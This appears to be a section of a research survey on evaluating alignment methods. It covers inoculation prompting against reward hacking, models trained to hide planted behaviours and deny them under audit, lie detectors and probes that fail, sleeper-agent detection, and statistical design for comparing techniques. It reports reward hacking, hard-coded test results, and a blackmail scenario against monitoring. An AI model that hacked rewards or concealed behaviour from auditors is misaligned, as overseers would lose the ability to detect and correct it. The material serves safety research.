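Other researchers have asked whether the model still hacks once the inoculation prompt is removed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports an earlier comparison by Wong and colleagues of inoculation prompting with two ways of responding to detected hacks. In their first results, from December 2025, inoculation gave only modest protection. Some runs rarely hacked in the final test, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also harmed coding performance most. A later summary in *Neologism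 Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also describes the protection as partial. In Khalifa and colleagues' environment, by contrast, models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the prompt and hardly ever without it.

| Study | Starting model | How the hack was introduced | Outcome measured | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude models | Synthetic documents or hints in the prompt | Broad misalignment | Prevented it |
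| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Hints in the prompt | Broad misalignment | Prevented it |
| Jose and Stastny | The same model, fine-tuned on documents that approve of hacking | Documents and hints in the prompt | Broad misalignment | Reduced it, but one prompt was unreliable |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Unprompted, found during training | Hacking without the prompt | Partial, and varied between runs |
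| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Hacks in 1.2% of the examples | Hacking without the prompt | Nearly eliminated it |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. Inoculation prompting did best when MacDiarmid and colleagues compared how far misbehaviour spread under different remedies, but it trailed penalties when Khalifa and colleagues compared how well the models still solved the puzzles. These rankings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can hack in every episode and still pass a test of broad misalignment.

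The gap between Wong and colleagues' results and those of Khalifa and colleagues is harder to explain, because both groups measured hacking without the prompt. One possible explanation is the starting model. Khalifa and colleagues' models had already seen examples of the hack that the inoculation prompt described, so training only had to link a familiar behaviour to the prompt. Qwen3-4B had to discover its hack, and may have tied it less closely to the prompt's wording.

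The studies also differ in their tasks, model sizes, number of runs and prompts, and research cited by Jose and Stastny found that more specific prompts can work better. None of the studies varies these factors one at a time, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement comes from the starting model.

Part of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt, whether or not it gives permission, according to work cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. A model that always sees the same text during training can come to depend on it, so removing the text weakens whatever the model learned, good or bad. A comparison should therefore include a neutral prompt that is also used only during training.

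### The same model before and after reading about hacking

Another part of Jose and Stastny's study comes closest to changing only the starting model. They wanted to know whether documents could inoculate a model in advance, so that later training would need no special prompt. They generated about 56,000 articles, essays and similar texts that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on them together with ordinary text. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

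Fine-tuning on the documents made the model speak well of reward hacking, keep to this view in debates, and approve of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the original model after the same training. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs that started from the fine-tuned model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five that started from the original scored between 0.25 and 0.36 (p = 0.008).

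Part of that difference existed before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning on the documents raised the model's score on one of the ten measures from about 0 to 0.9. This measure tests whether a model will use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, a scenario critics have called unrealistic. With that measure excluded, hacking training still raised the misalignment score about four times as much in the fine-tuned model (from 0.298 to 0.432) as in the original model (from 0.265 to 0.298).

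Inoculation prompting still helped the fine-tuned model, but one prompt, which says that hacking is okay, worked unreliably. This is odd because the documents already contained the same message. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. A researcher who tested that prompt only on the original model would have overestimated its reliability.

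Jose and Stastny wrote another set of documents, which claims that models that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original Llama showed no such tendency after learning to hack. When it was fine-tuned on these documents before learning to hack, it gave clearly more answers of this kind to ethical questions. Fine-tuning on documents thus created a new association, though it had failed to remove one that the model probably learned in pretraining. The technique may work better when it doesn't have to overturn an existing association, but the experiments cover only one model, one environment and two sets of documents.

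### Models that improve on random rewards

A model's earlier training can also make a worthless training signal look useful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with other models. Random rewards, and even rewards for a common wrong answer, again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. Whether training on random rewards beats not training at all therefore depends on the model. Correct rewards beat random ones on both models, but the gap on Qwen is under 8 points, which makes correct rewards look less important than they are.

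Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO, which limits ("clips") how far each update can change the probability of an answer. This limit favours behaviour that was already likely, so random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. A model without a helpful habit would gain nothing. One of Qwen's habits is to reason by writing code, even when it can't run the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that use code this way rose from about 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it.

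Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that Qwen's training data included the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of questions released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

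The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. If random rewards worked by bringing out a general skill in mathematics, they should have helped here too.

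This is strong evidence that memorisation explains much of the gain on MATH-500, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from clipping. In both explanations, random rewards draw out something the model already had. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by identifying layers in Qwen involved in the switch from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies clipping under random rewards, argues that the problems it used for training don't overlap with Qwen's training data. That argument concerns the training problems, whereas Wu and colleagues found the memorised questions in the benchmark used for testing.

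Some of the apparent gain comes from an unfair baseline. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when questions are in the standard chat format, so training that only adapts a model to the format looks like progress in mathematics. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement only raised its score to what it could reach without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the starting model with a better prompt, since changing the prompt requires no training.

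The same problem could affect comparisons of alignment techniques, many of which use Qwen models and check that task performance does not fall. A faulty monitor that penalises answers almost at random might appear harmless if the model would have improved under almost any reward. A run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the reward, and repeating the comparison on a second model family would show whether the ranking is specific to Qwen.

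## Choosing the models on which auditing tools are tested

If an investigator using an auditing tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore train a target model to have a known behaviour and not to admit to it, then compare the tools' detection rates. How the target is trained can determine which tools appear to work, just as a starting model's history can determine how much reward hacking a remedy has to prevent.

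### Four ways to build a target

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to test tools on models with different training histories. All 56 models in the main comparison are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback.

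Every behaviour has four targets, because the experimenters combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training against confession. The planting methods are:

- Synthetic documents. The model trains on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.
- Example conversations. The model imitates 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones.

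At this stage, many targets admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a model competent at hiding something wouldn't do. The experimenters therefore collected confessions from a model playing PRISM-4 and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained targets to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what not to say. KTO targets confessed less often than SFT targets, and targets trained on conversations confessed less often than those trained on documents.

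The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. With nothing but the ability to chat with the target, it serves as the baseline, the "plain agent". The experimenters compared this baseline with 12 tools:

- Four black-box tools, which change what goes into the target or how it replies. Text completion, for example, has the target continue a piece of raw text instead of answering in a chat.
- Five white-box tools, which read or alter the target's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into features that often have a recognisable meaning, and an activation oracle is a model that describes the activity in words.
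- Three scaffolded black-box tools, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all of the target's responses to them.

With 16 runs per target, each tool's detection rate in a group of 14 targets rests on 224 runs.

### Tools that stop helping on harder targets

The easiest targets to audit combined documents with SFT, and the hardest combined conversations with KTO.

| | Documents and SFT | Conversations and KTO |
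|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate across tools | 51.3% | 22.2% |
| White-box tools (average), compared with the plain agent | +6.7 points | −3.8 points |
| Scaffolded text completion, compared with the plain agent | +46.4 points | +2.1 points at most |

On the easiest targets, the plain agent, which had no added tool, succeeded in 40.2% of runs, while the white-box tools averaged 46.9% and scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. On the hardest targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the plain agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points, or about five runs in 224. The white-box tools also did worse than the plain agent, by 3.5 points, on targets that combined documents with KTO.

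The huge lead of scaffolded text completion therefore shrinks to almost nothing, while the white-box tools go from a gain to a loss. Whether an auditor should add a white-box tool then depends on the targets. If a share w of them resemble the easiest group and the rest resemble the two KTO groups equally, an average white-box tool changes the detection rate by

6.7w − 3.65(1 − w) points,

which is positive only when w is above about 35%.

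The gain is better established than the loss. A rate of 40% over 224 runs has a standard error of up to 3.3 points, and most of the noise comes from the plain agent, since the white-box averages cover five times as many runs. By that rough calculation, the gain of 6.7 points is a little under two standard errors, and the loss of 3.8 points is a little over one. The difference between the gain and the average loss is about 2.4 standard errors. So the white-box tools very probably help less on KTO targets, but the evidence that they do harm there is weak. The results of the nine tools that fell below the plain agent aren't independent evidence of harm, because a lucky set of runs for the plain agent would put them all behind.

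A single behaviour can also account for much of a tool's lead. One group of targets is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version with documents and SFT, the plain agent found this in one of 16 runs, the agent with sparse autoencoders in eight, and the agent with activation oracles in 14. Those 13 extra successes alone raise the oracles' average for the easiest group by 5.8 points.

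Sheshadri and colleagues also used this behaviour, along with five others, to develop their tools. They set the steering strength and noise-filtering thresholds on 12 targets, all trained with SFT. Some of the drop on KTO targets may therefore come from settings that suit SFT targets better. An auditor faced with an unfamiliar model would have the same problem, so the KTO results may be more realistic than the SFT results.

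Building targets can also introduce unintended faults. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models, about a fifth contained a reply in which the target continued past its own answer and made up the user's next message. Almost all of these came from KTO targets. An average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and reran every experiment. In a check on the worst-affected model, the fault fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%. Without the correction, the comparison would partly have measured how the fault affected each tool.

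### When the investigator misses the evidence

A detection rate depends on both the tool and the investigator using it. Haiku, the investigating agent, never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In a scaffolded version of the tool, a second model writes the inputs. This version reliably brought out behaviours planted through documents, but on those same behaviours the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Both versions have the target continue raw text, so the difference comes from the second model.

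Some tools distracted the agent from better ideas. One black-box tool gives the agent summaries of earlier conversations between the target and Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the plain agent did, and in half of those runs they used their questions to follow up on Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. On the easiest targets, agents with this tool scored 5 points below the plain agent.

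Honesty steering, a white-box tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty, scored 11 points below the plain agent on the easiest group. Steered targets often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The other four white-box tools average about 51% on that group, 11 points above the plain agent, but including honesty steering reduces the average gain to 6.7 points. Ranking white-box tools as a single category is therefore rather imprecise.

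An auditing agent can fail to use good evidence from its tools. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help from scaffolding, so a ranking obtained with Haiku 4.5 may not hold for a stronger investigator.

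### What the planting leaves behind

Text completion probably works so well on document-trained targets because it matches the format of their training. They learned about PRISM-4 from documents, and they tend to write similar text when they continue a document. White-box tools may also have this kind of advantage.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of a model's training in places where there shouldn't be any. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

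δ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before).

δ was related to the fine-tuning even though the web text was not. When the researchers translated δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of target. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the list included "Culinary".

One study tested 33 models, most of them trained on documents containing false facts. An agent based on GPT-5 that had the δ results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. However, the chat-only agent did very well on a set of models trained to play a word-guessing game, because they talked openly about the game.

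The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model can predict them better by always treating cake-related text as more likely. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activity that lies along δ with the original model's activity. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text.

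Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Once there was as much unrelated text as documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the subject. However, the mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so the 91% is better evidence about narrowly trained targets than about commercial models.

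This could explain part of the pattern in AuditBench. Half of the conversations used to train in a behaviour were ordinary, whereas all 40,000 documents described the behaviour. If the documents left a stronger trace, white-box tools could help more on the targets trained on them. But AuditBench's tools don't compare a target with the original model, so the link is only plausible.

### The same secret game with different training data

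A more direct example comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of target to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it:

- Taboo targets give hints about a secret word.
- Side-constraint targets obey an instruction that appears in the prompt in encoded form.
- User-gender targets give advice that suits either a man or a woman, without having been told which the user is.

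A smaller model then guessed the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool. When the target was asked directly about its secret, tools that supply the first few words of a reply and let the target continue succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender targets. On Taboo, white-box tools did best. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the Taboo training, which strongly suppresses the secret word in English, so the target rarely writes the word even though its internal activity still contains it.

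A revised version of the study mixed unrelated chat data into the targets' training. Tools that supply the first words of the target's response then performed best, and according to a footnote, the earlier Taboo targets had made white-box tools "unrealistically effective". A researcher who tested tools only on the earlier targets would have recommended the wrong kind for the revised ones.

The prompts given to a target also affect how well the tools work. White-box tools helped on most targets when the prompts were ordinary requests that required the secret. When the prompts demanded the secret outright, the target could refuse without drawing on it, so the tools often had nothing to read in its internal activity. Something similar might happen with AuditBench's KTO targets, which were trained most effectively not to confess. Four of the five white-box tools there don't depend on a confession,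 but three of them read the target's activity on a fixed set of 50 probing prompts, and a target that deflects those prompts may leave little for them to detect.

### Techniques for honesty and lie detection

Honesty techniques are meant to make a model tell the truth, and lie detectors judge whether its statements are lies. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of techniques of both kinds on a varied set of models trained to be dishonest. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of that work, reports that simple approaches did best across the five test settings. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%.

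The best simple lie detector, asking the model separately whether its own statement was false, reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen true statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other detectors depend more on the kind of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies from open models. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but the trained detectors reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. This was barely better than the same detectors with a prompt and no training, and larger models with only a prompt often did better. A test that used only familiar types of lie would make the training look like a large improvement.

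Probes of a model's internal activity can fail even more badly. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a public lie-detection contest, found the performance of white-box methods "highly situational". All five probes it tested did worse than chance on at least one new dataset. Reversing a probe's verdicts would fix its score on that dataset, but an auditor who doesn't know which statements are lies can't tell when to reverse them.

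The models in these tests may also not always be lying. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and a model trained to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that existing targets often fail to meet this condition, which makes both the successes and the failures of past detectors hard to interpret. A detector that looks for a conflict between statement and belief would correctly find none in such a target, but the test would count this as a miss. Cooney et al. built 13 reasoning models and used the models' written reasoning to check that each one held the belief it was hiding.

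### Behaviours that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged from broad training. Anthropic had raised the same question about sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. Simple probes predicted the misbehaviour well across several base models and training methods, because the models' internal activations differ strongly depending on whether a prompt will trigger it. It remained an open question whether the difference would be as clear in a model that became deceptive without such training.

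Planted behaviours remain useful because they let researchers count what an investigator misses. If an investigator finds something odd in an ordinary model, further tests can confirm it and so show that the auditing tool works. But a detection rate also requires a count of the misses, which researchers usually can't get for an ordinary model because they don't know everything there was to find.

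*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) describes a case where researchers know the correct answers without having to plant a secret in the model. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers collected 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, checked the facts with a second model, and counted how many of them each answer mentioned or contradicted.

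Some results on two Qwen3 models agree with those from planted targets. Fine-tuning on general honesty data was again among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers, along with including examples of truthful answers in the prompt and sampling without the chat format. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored one. The strongest honesty techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every false answer. These results support those techniques better than another set of planted targets would have.

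Tools that supply the first words of a reply were less effective on one of the two Qwen models because it always reasons before it answers. Supplying the first words of its answer also increased the number of lies. The researchers had considered testing a third model, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods.

Censored models are a natural test only in a limited sense, because their developers deliberately trained them to censor and the auditor knows which subjects to ask about. AuditBench is harder because the auditor must work out from scratch what is wrong with a model. A tool that gets one model to state true facts about Tiananmen might not reveal that another model favours Russia.

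The choice of questions could also change the winner. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those the models answered least accurately, but preferred questions the models sometimes lied about and sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused. They expect that "abliteration", which removes a model's internal signal for refusing, would have easily come first if they had chosen the refused questions.

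## Deciding how many environments and seeds to run, and testing the ranking

A laboratory that can do 60 training runs per technique could run ten seeds in each of six environments or one seed in each of 60. The average scores from these two designs support different claims, because extra seeds show how much the results in a given set of environments depend on chance, while extra environments show how much the gap between two techniques changes from one environment to the next.

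### The variance of an average gap

As before, the gap between techniques A and B in one environment, measured with one seed, is the sum of an average gap, an interaction and noise. Here the average gap is the mean over the whole population of environments that the tested ones come from, and the interaction is how far the true gap in one environment departs from it. The interaction is the same for every seed, so averaging over S seeds divides the variance of the seed noise by S and leaves the interaction alone. Averaging over E environments divides both by E:

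variance of the mean difference = interaction variance / E + seed variance / (E × S).

S appears only in the second term, so no matter how many seeds you run, only more environments can shrink the first term.

The formula assumes that the environments are independent random draws from the population, which is rarely true. For example, six variants of the same maze provide less information than six unrelated tasks.

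### Six environments and two intervals

Suppose A's lead over B in six environments is +20, +15, +12, −5, −8 and +2 points, with a mean of 6. Ten seeds per environment give each difference a standard error of 2 points.

If seed noise is the only source of error, the standard error of the mean is 2/√6, or about 0.8, and the 95% interval is 4.4 to 7.6. If the six environments are themselves a sample, the standard error is calculated from the standard deviation of the six differences, which is 11.4. That gives 11.4/√6, or about 4.6. With so few environments, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, so the 95% interval is −5.9 to 17.9.

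The narrow interval supports the claim that A beats B on average in these six environments, weighted equally. The wide interval applies to environments of this kind in general, and it doesn't show that A beats B on average there, because B could well be better. Neither interval predicts the gap in a single new environment. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, that gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −25 to 37.

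The observed variance of the differences is 129. Seed noise contributes 4 of this, so the interaction variance is about 125. The table shows what other designs would achieve with these variances if the mean gap stayed at 6.

| Environments | Seeds in each | Runs per technique | 95% interval for environments of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | −5.9 to 17.9 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | −5.7 to 17.7 |
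| 12 | 5 | 60 | −1.3 to 13.3 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 2.7 to 9.3 |

Running a hundred times as many seeds barely changes the interval, while spreading the original 60 runs over 30 environments is enough to exclude zero. Using only one seed per environment has drawbacks, though. New environments take work to build, and a single seed can't show whether a loss in a particular environment is a true reversal or bad luck.

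### How much comes from each source

Reveron-Fonseca estimated these quantities for two agents in a small grid world, one with memory and one without. With 64 test levels, measuring the gap between their scores to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only those levels and 178 if it covers new ones. No number of seeds would measure the memory-free agent's own score on new levels that precisely, because the uncertainty from having only 64 levels already exceeds 5 points.

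Agent leaderboards have a similar limit. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variation in scores on nine benchmarks among models, tasks and scaffolds. They define the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = variance of lasting differences / (that variance + the variance of whatever else can change the ranking).

Rankings of model-scaffold combinations were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves were less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84, because most benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds and some models do better in one scaffold than another. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10 on any benchmark, and on the least reliable one only from 0.148 to 0.153.

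Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections come from a statistical model that treats the benchmarks as equally informative.

Scores can be stable across repeated runs and still be a poor guide to performance on new tasks. *cua-speedrun* ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. These counts imply a standard error of about 1 point from chance in a single run and nearly 5 points from having only 50 tasks. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, reports standard deviations below half a point across three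 seeds, but warns against using that figure to compare models because the test items never changed.

Results can also vary more between seeds than between environments. In tests of mathematical reasoning, Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, and scores varied most on sets of 30 and 40 questions. A laboratory can use a small pilot with repeated runs to find out which source of variation is larger before it spends the rest of its budget.

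Pairing the runs reduces seed noise at no extra cost. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If both techniques begin with the same network weights and face the same starting states, some of the same randomness affects both, so the covariance between their scores is positive and the variance of the difference falls. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that using the same seed number for both doesn't guarantee this. If one generator supplies all the random numbers, a technique with a larger network uses more of them before the first episode, so the two start in different states. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment solves the problem.

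### Runs that fail

A confidence interval for a mean shows how precisely researchers know the mean. It narrows as they add runs, even if a third of the runs fail.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. Only about 32% of the distributions of performance were consistent with a bell curve, and many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks. In one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, but these failures clustered more than one standard deviation from the mean.

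Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the possible range. By this measure, adding normalisation layers to the network made PPO more consistent but hardly affected SAC. A technique's effect on reliability, like its effect on the average score, can therefore depend on the algorithm.

Few alignment comparisons have enough runs to estimate a 5th percentile. If a remedy for reward hacking fails in 10% of training runs, three seeds will show no failure 73% of the time, and ten seeds will show none 35% of the time. It takes 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

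### What summary statistics hide

Suppose we run two techniques once in each of eight environments and score them by the percentage of episodes without hacking. Technique A scores 90 in six environments and 0 in the other two. Technique B scores 85 in all eight.

| Statistic | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.5 | 85 |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 85 |
| Share of runs above 50 | 75% | 100% |
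| Share of runs above 87 | 75% | 0% |

The *interquartile mean* pools the runs from all environments, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for experiments with few runs. One very high Atari score can dominate an ordinary mean, and the paper found that medians needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable on a benchmark of 26 games. But here the interquartile mean ranks A first because it discards both of A's total failures, so it is a poor choice when the technique is supposed to prevent rare failures.

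The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of A beats a run of B in a randomly chosen environment. In this example it is 75%, because A wins in six of the eight environments. This measure ignores the size of each win, so A's six 5-point leads outweigh its two 85-point losses. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for published claims on Procgen, they found probabilities of only 50% to 70% for some of the reported improvements.

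A *performance profile* shows the share of runs that score above each threshold. The last two rows of the table are two points on such a curve. The profile shows A's failures but not which environments they happened in. The two curves also cross, so the profile alone doesn't produce a ranking.

Each of these statistics needs a margin of error, and the *stratified bootstrap* is a common way to get one. For each environment, a program draws runs at random from that environment's original runs, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then recalculates the statistic, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the mean in the earlier example, this range would be close to 4.4 to 7.6. It doesn't cover new environments, because every resample contains the same ones. To cover them, the program would have to resample the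 environments too, and six are too few for this to work well.

Some researchers report a *top group* instead of a single winner. In their 2024 position paper, Jordan and colleagues count the algorithms whose confidence intervals overlap with the top-ranked algorithm's interval. This avoids naming a winner on weak evidence, but techniques in the same group aren't necessarily equally good. A noisier experiment has wider intervals and so a larger group. Overlap is also a weak test, since a paired comparison can detect a difference between two techniques whose separate intervals overlap.

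*Rank correlation* measures the agreement between whole rankings and gives no special weight to first place. If the top two of ten techniques swap and the rest keep their order, Kendall's τ is still 0.96 and Spearman's correlation 0.99, although the winner has changed. Swaps among techniques with nearly identical scores also lower the correlation, even though they mean little.

By this measure, Ndzomga's rule of keeping only tasks of medium difficulty did well on every benchmark that had enough such tasks. Random subsets varied more from benchmark to benchmark. The worst random draw still reached 0.96 on Terminal-Bench, but on the scientific coding benchmark, where each subset had only four tasks, the worst was −0.19, slightly closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order. Choosing only the hardest tasks also worked badly, averaging 0.64 over all benchmarks, because almost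 every agent fails them.

The subsets predicted the agents' actual scores much less accurately than their ranks, especially when the agents or scaffolds were new. So a subset that correctly ranks remedies for reward hacking may still not show whether the best one reduces hacking to an acceptable level.

### Tuning and selection

Researchers usually know their own technique better than its rivals and spend longer tuning it. Patterson and colleagues show how much this can matter by repeating a comparison from the paper that introduced SAC, in which SAC beat DDPG on HalfCheetah. The original used five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's average was lower than the published figure, and they came close to that figure only by choosing the best five seeds. They then tuned DDPG for HalfCheetah and gave it a different kind of exploration noise, which made it competitive with SAC and probably better.

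An equal tuning budget gives every technique the same number of trial settings, the same computing time, and the same data for choosing among those settings. Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for each of two new memory-free agents, on seeds kept out of the final comparison. One agent's success rate, averaged over training, was 62% with the best learning rate and 12% with the worst, so a poor default could have greatly lowered its score. The agent with memory kept its original learning rate, and tuning it too might have increased its lead.

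In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) argue that tuning first and reporting afterwards hides how hard an algorithm is to use, a problem that remains even when tuning budgets are equal. They point out that if an algorithm treated every parameter of its policy as a setting to tune, the tuning would do all the learning and the algorithm would look perfect. The usual error bars also leave out chance in the tuning. They propose defining each algorithm completely, so that it chooses its own settings within every run, at random if necessary. This measures how well an algorithm works without expert help, which may not interest a laboratory that will tune its technique anyway.

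Choosing a setting by its score in the test environment inflates the result, even if every technique has the same budget. If eight settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the eight will look 2.8 points better than it is, on average. The side-effects experiments had this problem because the hidden measure used to pick the best of eight penalty weights was also the one reported. Choosing settings in one set of environments and reporting results from another avoids this. Reveron-Fonseca built a sealed set of 64 new levels and opened it only after committing to the main analysis.

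### Correcting for many comparisons

Five techniques give ten pairs to compare. If none of them truly differed and the tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 40% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.5%.

*Holm's correction* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

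Looking for reversals also involves many tests, because each environment could show one. In the six-environment example, A's 8-point loss is four standard errors from zero and is significant under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Its 5-point loss is 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.012, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.008. Holm's method tests the other four clear differences first, and all four are significant. The threshold for the 5-point loss is then 0.025, so it counts as significant too. The 2-point win remains undecided.

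Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing a new component by adding it to two existing algorithms and comparing each only with its original version.

### When a rigorous ranking costs too much

Jordan and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that a rigorous ranking takes more computation than most researchers have. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 classic environments to closely approximate the true scores. Then they drew thousands of smaller experiments from these results and checked how often the bootstrap intervals contained the true scores. They concluded that the intervals need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds when the environments are weighted so that no algorithm can win through the weights alone.

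Many well-known papers used between one and five seeds. Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic and found bootstrap intervals adequate from about ten runs, but they studied medians and interquartile means on a different benchmark. The number of seeds needed also depends on the gap between algorithms, and far fewer are enough to identify an algorithm that dominates everywhere.

Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but mainly as a check after experiments that test how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 papers from a 2022 conference and found benchmark comparisons in 91% and tests of how an algorithm works in 35%.

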